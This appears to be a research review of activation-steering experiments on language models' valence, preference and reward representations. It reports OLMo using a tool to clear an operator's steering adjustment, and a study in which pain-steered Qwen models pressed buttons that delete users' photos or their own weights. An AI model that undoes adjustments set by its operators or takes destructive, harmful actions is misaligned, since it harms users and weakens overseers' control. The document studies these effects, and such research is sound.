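Each session used two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over 12 turns, the researchers used prompts to place the model in each zone six times and asked for a few sentences about its experience there. They steered the model only during the turns about one randomly chosen zone. Then they turned the steering off and asked the model to name the zone it would continue in.

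They measured the result as a choice margin:

*m* = log *P*(steered zone) − log *P*(other zone)

Yu and colleagues used the same kind of contrast for answer mass. The model leans towards the steered zone when the margin is positive and towards the other zone when it is negative.

Steering changed what the models wrote as well as what they chose. OLMo described birdsong and a winding forest path under positive steering, and flickering lights and a crushing silence under negative steering. These descriptions were still in the conversation when the model chose, so it could have picked the forest based only on what it had written.

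Berg and Kaiser used the key-value cache to separate the effect of the words from the effect of steering on the model's internal state. When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and the value is the information they take from it. ("Value" here has nothing to do with good or bad.) The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Steering alters the activations that produce the keys and values, so two caches can differ even if they come from the same text.

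The researchers therefore processed each finished transcript again without steering to produce a clean cache. The margin with the clean cache measures the effect of the words alone. Subtracting it from the margin with the original cache gives what the hidden state adds. If the original margin is 2.0 and the clean one is 1.2, the words account for 1.2 and the hidden state for 0.8. Over 300 sessions with OLMo, both parts rose as the dose went from negative to positive.

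The steered text might still have mattered indirectly, for example if models favour a match between the tone of a passage and the hidden state behind it. In a second design, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran this fixed text through the model, steering it only during one zone's turns.

In one such session, OLMo had described Zone W6 as a cosy room and Zone H0 as a sterile laboratory. Without steering, its margin in favour of W6 was 1.78, or odds of about 6 to 1. Positive steering on the W6 turns raised the margin to 3.53, or about 34 to 1. The model would have chosen W6 either way, so steering strengthened an existing leaning without changing the choice. Across 160 sessions, the margin rose steadily with the dose, by about as much as the hidden part had in the first design.

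Positive steering still shifted choices toward the steered zone in all seven models when the descriptions were removed and each turn contained only the statement that the model was in a zone, followed by an empty reply. In Gemma, though, some random directions had effects at least as large.

Earlier work on choice and valence stated the valence in the prompt. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B play a game in which it picked a number to win points, with a stated amount of pain attached to choosing 3 or pleasure attached to choosing 2. Steering along the difference between the pleasure and pain prompts changed the model's preference between the two numbers. But word counts alone retained much of the information that distinguished the pleasure prompts from the pain prompts, and the prompts also singled out different numbers. Part of the vector may therefore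 have made one digit more salient. Random zone labels and fixed text rule out both problems.

### Could the steered zone merely stand out?

Steering only one zone makes its stored state unusual, and a model might choose the zone for that reason alone. The signed-versus-unsigned test from the brain studies can check for this, with positive and negative steering in place of loved and hated foods. If steering only makes a zone stand out, the margin should move the same way at both signs, so standing out can't fully explain a signed effect, where the margin rises at one sign and falls at the other.

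A signed effect still doesn't establish an attitude, because the positive vector could just make the model more likely to say the zone's name and the negative vector less likely. Berg and Kaiser therefore also asked the model which zone it would rather avoid. The table shows how the probability of naming the steered zone should change under four explanations.

| Explanation | "Continue", positive dose | "Continue", negative dose | "Avoid", positive dose | "Avoid", negative dose |
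|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any steering makes the zone stand out | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| Any steering makes the zone unattractive | falls | falls | rises | rises |
| Positive steering makes the name readier to say, negative steering less ready | rises | falls | rises | falls |
| The zone takes on the valence of the steering | rises | falls | falls | rises |

The results match the last row. In every model where steering affected the "continue" question, the effect reversed for the "avoid" question, and in OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B it was considerably larger for the "avoid" question. Reversing the steering's sign while rebuilding the cache could also reverse the preference, even when the descriptions of the zone were pleasant.

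Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. But a random direction is unlikely to correspond to a meaningful concept, so Berg and Kaiser also built vectors for three ordinary contrasts (indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow). These were almost at right angles to the valence vector. In the five models with a clear valence effect, they changed the models' choices less than the valence vector did.

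Some of the ordinary vectors shifted the margin in the same direction whether their sign was positive or negative, which Berg and Kaiser interpret as a general preference against steered zones. A researcher who tested only one sign could have concluded that a model dislikes large places, even though the other sign would have suggested that it dislikes small ones too.

These vectors aren't a perfect control. To check them, the researchers steered the models while asking whether their surroundings were, for example, indoor or outdoor. Most answers moved as intended, but in Gemma the "indoor" vector made the answer "indoor" less likely, so that vector can't show how much the concept of being indoors would affect a choice.

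In most models, steering seems to have changed how favourable the zone was without erasing its description. When the researchers asked for a word-for-word copy of the first passage about a zone, accuracy stayed high and roughly constant across doses in five models, but fell at large doses in Gemma and Mistral.

### Two models that don't fit

With fixed text, the hidden effect was robust in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. When the models wrote their descriptions under steering, only four showed the full pattern.

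Berg and Kaiser also combined the two questions by taking half the difference between the "continue" and "avoid" margins, which cancels any tendency to name a zone regardless of the question. On this combined measure, the valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B, the whole effect came from the "avoid" question. Perhaps that model uses the stored valence only when choosing what to reject, or perhaps positive steering made it favor the zone more but also made it less likely to name the zone, so the two effects cancelled out under "continue".

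The effect on Gemma shrank at the largest doses, and the model tended to avoid any steered zone as the dose grew. Gilg and colleagues had changed Gemma's task choices very effectively with their preference vector, so the weak result here doesn't mean that steering can't change its choices. The two experiments used different vectors, doses and tasks.

### Whose valence is it?

A model might choose the positively steered zone because it has stored something like a memory of its own good state there. To test this, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the fixed text so that someone called Maya made the visits. They steered the passages about her visits and then asked the model to make its own choice, using the combined measure.

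Steering Maya's visits worked about as well as steering the model's own. The effect of steering her visits divided by the effect of steering the model's own was 1.08 in OLMo, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama, the three models tested. These ratios depended on the prompt's wording, and became 1.11, 1.20 and 0.69 when the prompt announced that the model would be sent to one of the zones. No model showed a consistently larger effect for its own visits.

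When both visitors appeared in the same conversation, it mattered somewhat whose visits were steered. Steering Maya's visits had 88% as much effect on OLMo's own choice as steering OLMo's visits, and the corresponding figure for Qwen2.5-32B was 80%. When the models predicted Maya's choice instead, steering her visits had the larger effect. But in OLMo, steering along random directions also had a larger effect when applied to the chooser's visits, so part of this pattern may come from a general tendency to give those visits more weight.

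The researchers also asked the models to predict which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. Steering moved these predictions at least as much as it moved the models' own choices. Sam has no reason to prefer a zone he knows nothing about, so the models seem to have treated the zone as good or bad for anyone. Berg and Kaiser point out that this could also be a failure to keep track of what Sam knows.

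They compare the result to conditioned place preference, in which an animal comes to favour the place where it received something pleasant. The models also formed a preference about a place, but they did so just as easily from somebody else's visit as from their own. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, argues that such states must in some sense belong to whoever has them. The results with Maya and Sam give little sign that the models had states of their own in this sense. They are better evidence of an evaluative attitude to the zone, which only requires the model to represent the zone as good or bad and to choose accordingly.

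### When the link to choice appears

OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could look for the stage at which valence begins to guide choice. The base version has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The final Instruct version has also had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

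All four versions processed the same transcripts, which the Instruct version had written under steering. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model, still small after supervised fine-tuning, and close to its final size after preference optimisation. The last training stage reduced it slightly. The valence direction hardly changed between versions. Vectors built separately from each version had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.995, and using each version's own vector gave essentially the same results.

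A direction for valence can therefore exist in a model well before it guides the model's choices. A probe on the base model could have separated the good passages from the bad ones, and a researcher might have taken this separation for a preference that the model didn't yet act on. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model learns to associate positive representations with preferred answers during preference optimisation.

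A simpler possibility is that later training taught the model to answer such questions from the conversation, without giving valence any special role. The visible words also had little effect in the base model, so even an openly pleasant description hardly influenced its choice. Testing a neutral choice, such as which zone the model had described as larger, would help to tell these explanations apart. The evidence also comes from a single family of models.

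### Removing the steering

In a final experiment, OLMo could control the steering. The prompts described a "technical configuration session" in which an operator applied an unexplained adjustment to the model. After two replies under steering, the model received two tools, one to apply the adjustment to its next response and one to clear it. The researchers recorded which tools it used over the next eight turns, in 200 conversations for each condition. Starting with the second of these turns, the steering was on unless the model changed it.

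| Steering | Share of steered turns on which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full dose | about 35% |
| Negative, half dose | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random directions | about 7% |

OLMo removed negative steering far more often than other kinds, and more often at the higher dose. It sometimes did so in the same reply where it denied having any experiences.

OLMo didn't clearly seek out positive steering. The tool let the model choose the strength of the adjustment. After exposure to full-strength positive steering, OLMo used the tool at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 6.5% after exposure to random directions. But it also used the tool in 10% of conversations without any steering, which was not significantly different from 13.5%. A signed value scale should make positive states attractive as well as negative ones unattractive, and the evidence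 for that attraction is weak.

The removal result also doesn't show whether the model responded to its hidden state or to its visible words. Negative steering changes what the model writes, so the model could have cleared the adjustment after reading its own troubled replies. It might also have become more likely to use tools in general, although it still rarely used the other tool in later turns.

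Tagliabue and colleagues used a pain vector to steer Qwen2.5 models that could press buttons with harmful effects, such as deleting a user's photos or the model's own weights. The steered models chose these buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, versus at most 5% without steering, even when pressing them offered no relief. When the steered 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it picked the harmful one 94% of the time. The researchers concluded that steering had disrupted the models' avoidance of harm more than it had prompted them to escape pain. That explanation doesn't directly apply to OLMo, whose reset tool did no damage, but pressing a button that ends a state still isn't enough to show that a model pressed it to end that state.

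### Good, or going well?

The valence vector could represent something narrower than good and bad, such as how well the model is doing at a task. Two studies of reward suggest that models track this, and such tracking could produce many of the same results.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained several models to move through a maze of emojis. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and a third a very small penalty for each step. The researchers chose emojis with no pleasant or unpleasant associations and repeated the training with the rewards swapped. They made a reward vector by taking the average activation on paths that ended at the rewarded emoji and subtracting the average on the other paths. They made a punishment vector in the same way.

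The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, partly because each was built by subtracting the average used for the other. If the averages for the three emojis were equally far apart, the vectors would have a cosine of −0.5 even without a common scale of good and bad. Subtracting only the neutral emoji's average is a fairer test, because equally distant averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, and the vectors were still opposed. If they had represented only that something notable had happened, they should have pointed the same way, so this is good evidence of a signed representation.

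Steering with the punishment vector led to gloomier self-reports, more refusals, lower confidence and loops of self-correction, while the reward vector had the opposite effects. These effects also appeared in models that had never been trained on the maze, so the training had used an existing direction. They largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so reward itself wasn't essential. On this evidence, Han and colleagues describe the direction as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals.

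The reward–punishment axis is less closely related to emotional valence than the *R*² of 0.948 that Hollowell quoted for the pair suggests. According to Williams, its cosine with the main axis of the emotion vectors was only 0.12, so the two share about 1.4% of their squared length. Both figures can be right, because readings along two directions can agree closely on one set of emotions even if the directions are nearly at right angles.

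Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B without training the model on a reward. They used 300 scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the next paragraph after the player works out the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it, when the dash had already assured success.

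Readings along this value axis were higher when Qwen judged its answer to a mathematics problem correct, and they dropped just before it wrote a phrase such as "Wait". Steering upwards along the axis made the model more confident and less likely to change course. The effect on "yes" responses reversed when the question was whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply promote "yes".

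Jiang and colleagues regard their axis as related to the one from the maze. The main evidence is that both axes affect confidence and self-correction in the same way. The studies used models of different sizes, so nobody can compare the two published vectors by cosine similarity.

Preference optimisation can attach the value axis to an arbitrary word. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to choose a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. Afterwards, the trained word had the highest reading along the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. Models that used their trained word in variable names wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards confidence. But the trained models chose their word 88% of the time, so the axis accounts for only part of the choice. In their example prompt, the researchers also ask for the item that "stands out" the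 most, which makes the trained preference hard to distinguish from salience.

Steering along the value axis at an option's name in the prompt didn't make Qwen choose that option more often. The selection rate was highest near zero and fell with steering in either direction. Steering along a second direction, the "boundary" axis, raised selection from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues built this axis by comparing the paragraph written after the first +1 with the one written just before it. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of likely to win approval, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its own progress. Asking which item stands out least would be a useful check on the boundary axis too.

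This is some evidence against equating the hidden valence of the zones with expected success, because the valence vector changed choices when Berg and Kaiser added it to earlier text. But they used different models and a different kind of choice, and their passages don't rule out expected success as the explanation. The pleasant passage about code that compiles on the first try also describes a success, and the unpleasant one about a login page that keeps reloading also describes a failure. If the neutral passages rarely involved success or failure, the cleaning step would have left that difference in the vector. A model's choice of the positively steered zone could then reflect expected success.

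Expected success could also explain why OLMo cleared negative steering. Lowering the value axis makes a model abandon its current approach and try another, and calling a reset tool is one way to do that. It would also explain why OLMo showed no attraction to positive steering, since high expected success gives a model no reason to change anything.

Neither explanation reduces the zone results to salience, because expected success can also be positive or negative. But success and pleasantness can occur separately. Williams gives the examples of a chess player who calmly follows how the game is going without much pleasure or displeasure, and of an unexpected pleasant smell that serves no goal. Researchers could build one vector from passages about successes and failures that involve little pleasure or displeasure, and another from passages about pleasant and unpleasant experiences in which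 nobody is pursuing a goal. Testing each vector in the fixed-text experiment, with both signs and both questions, would show which one changes the choice.
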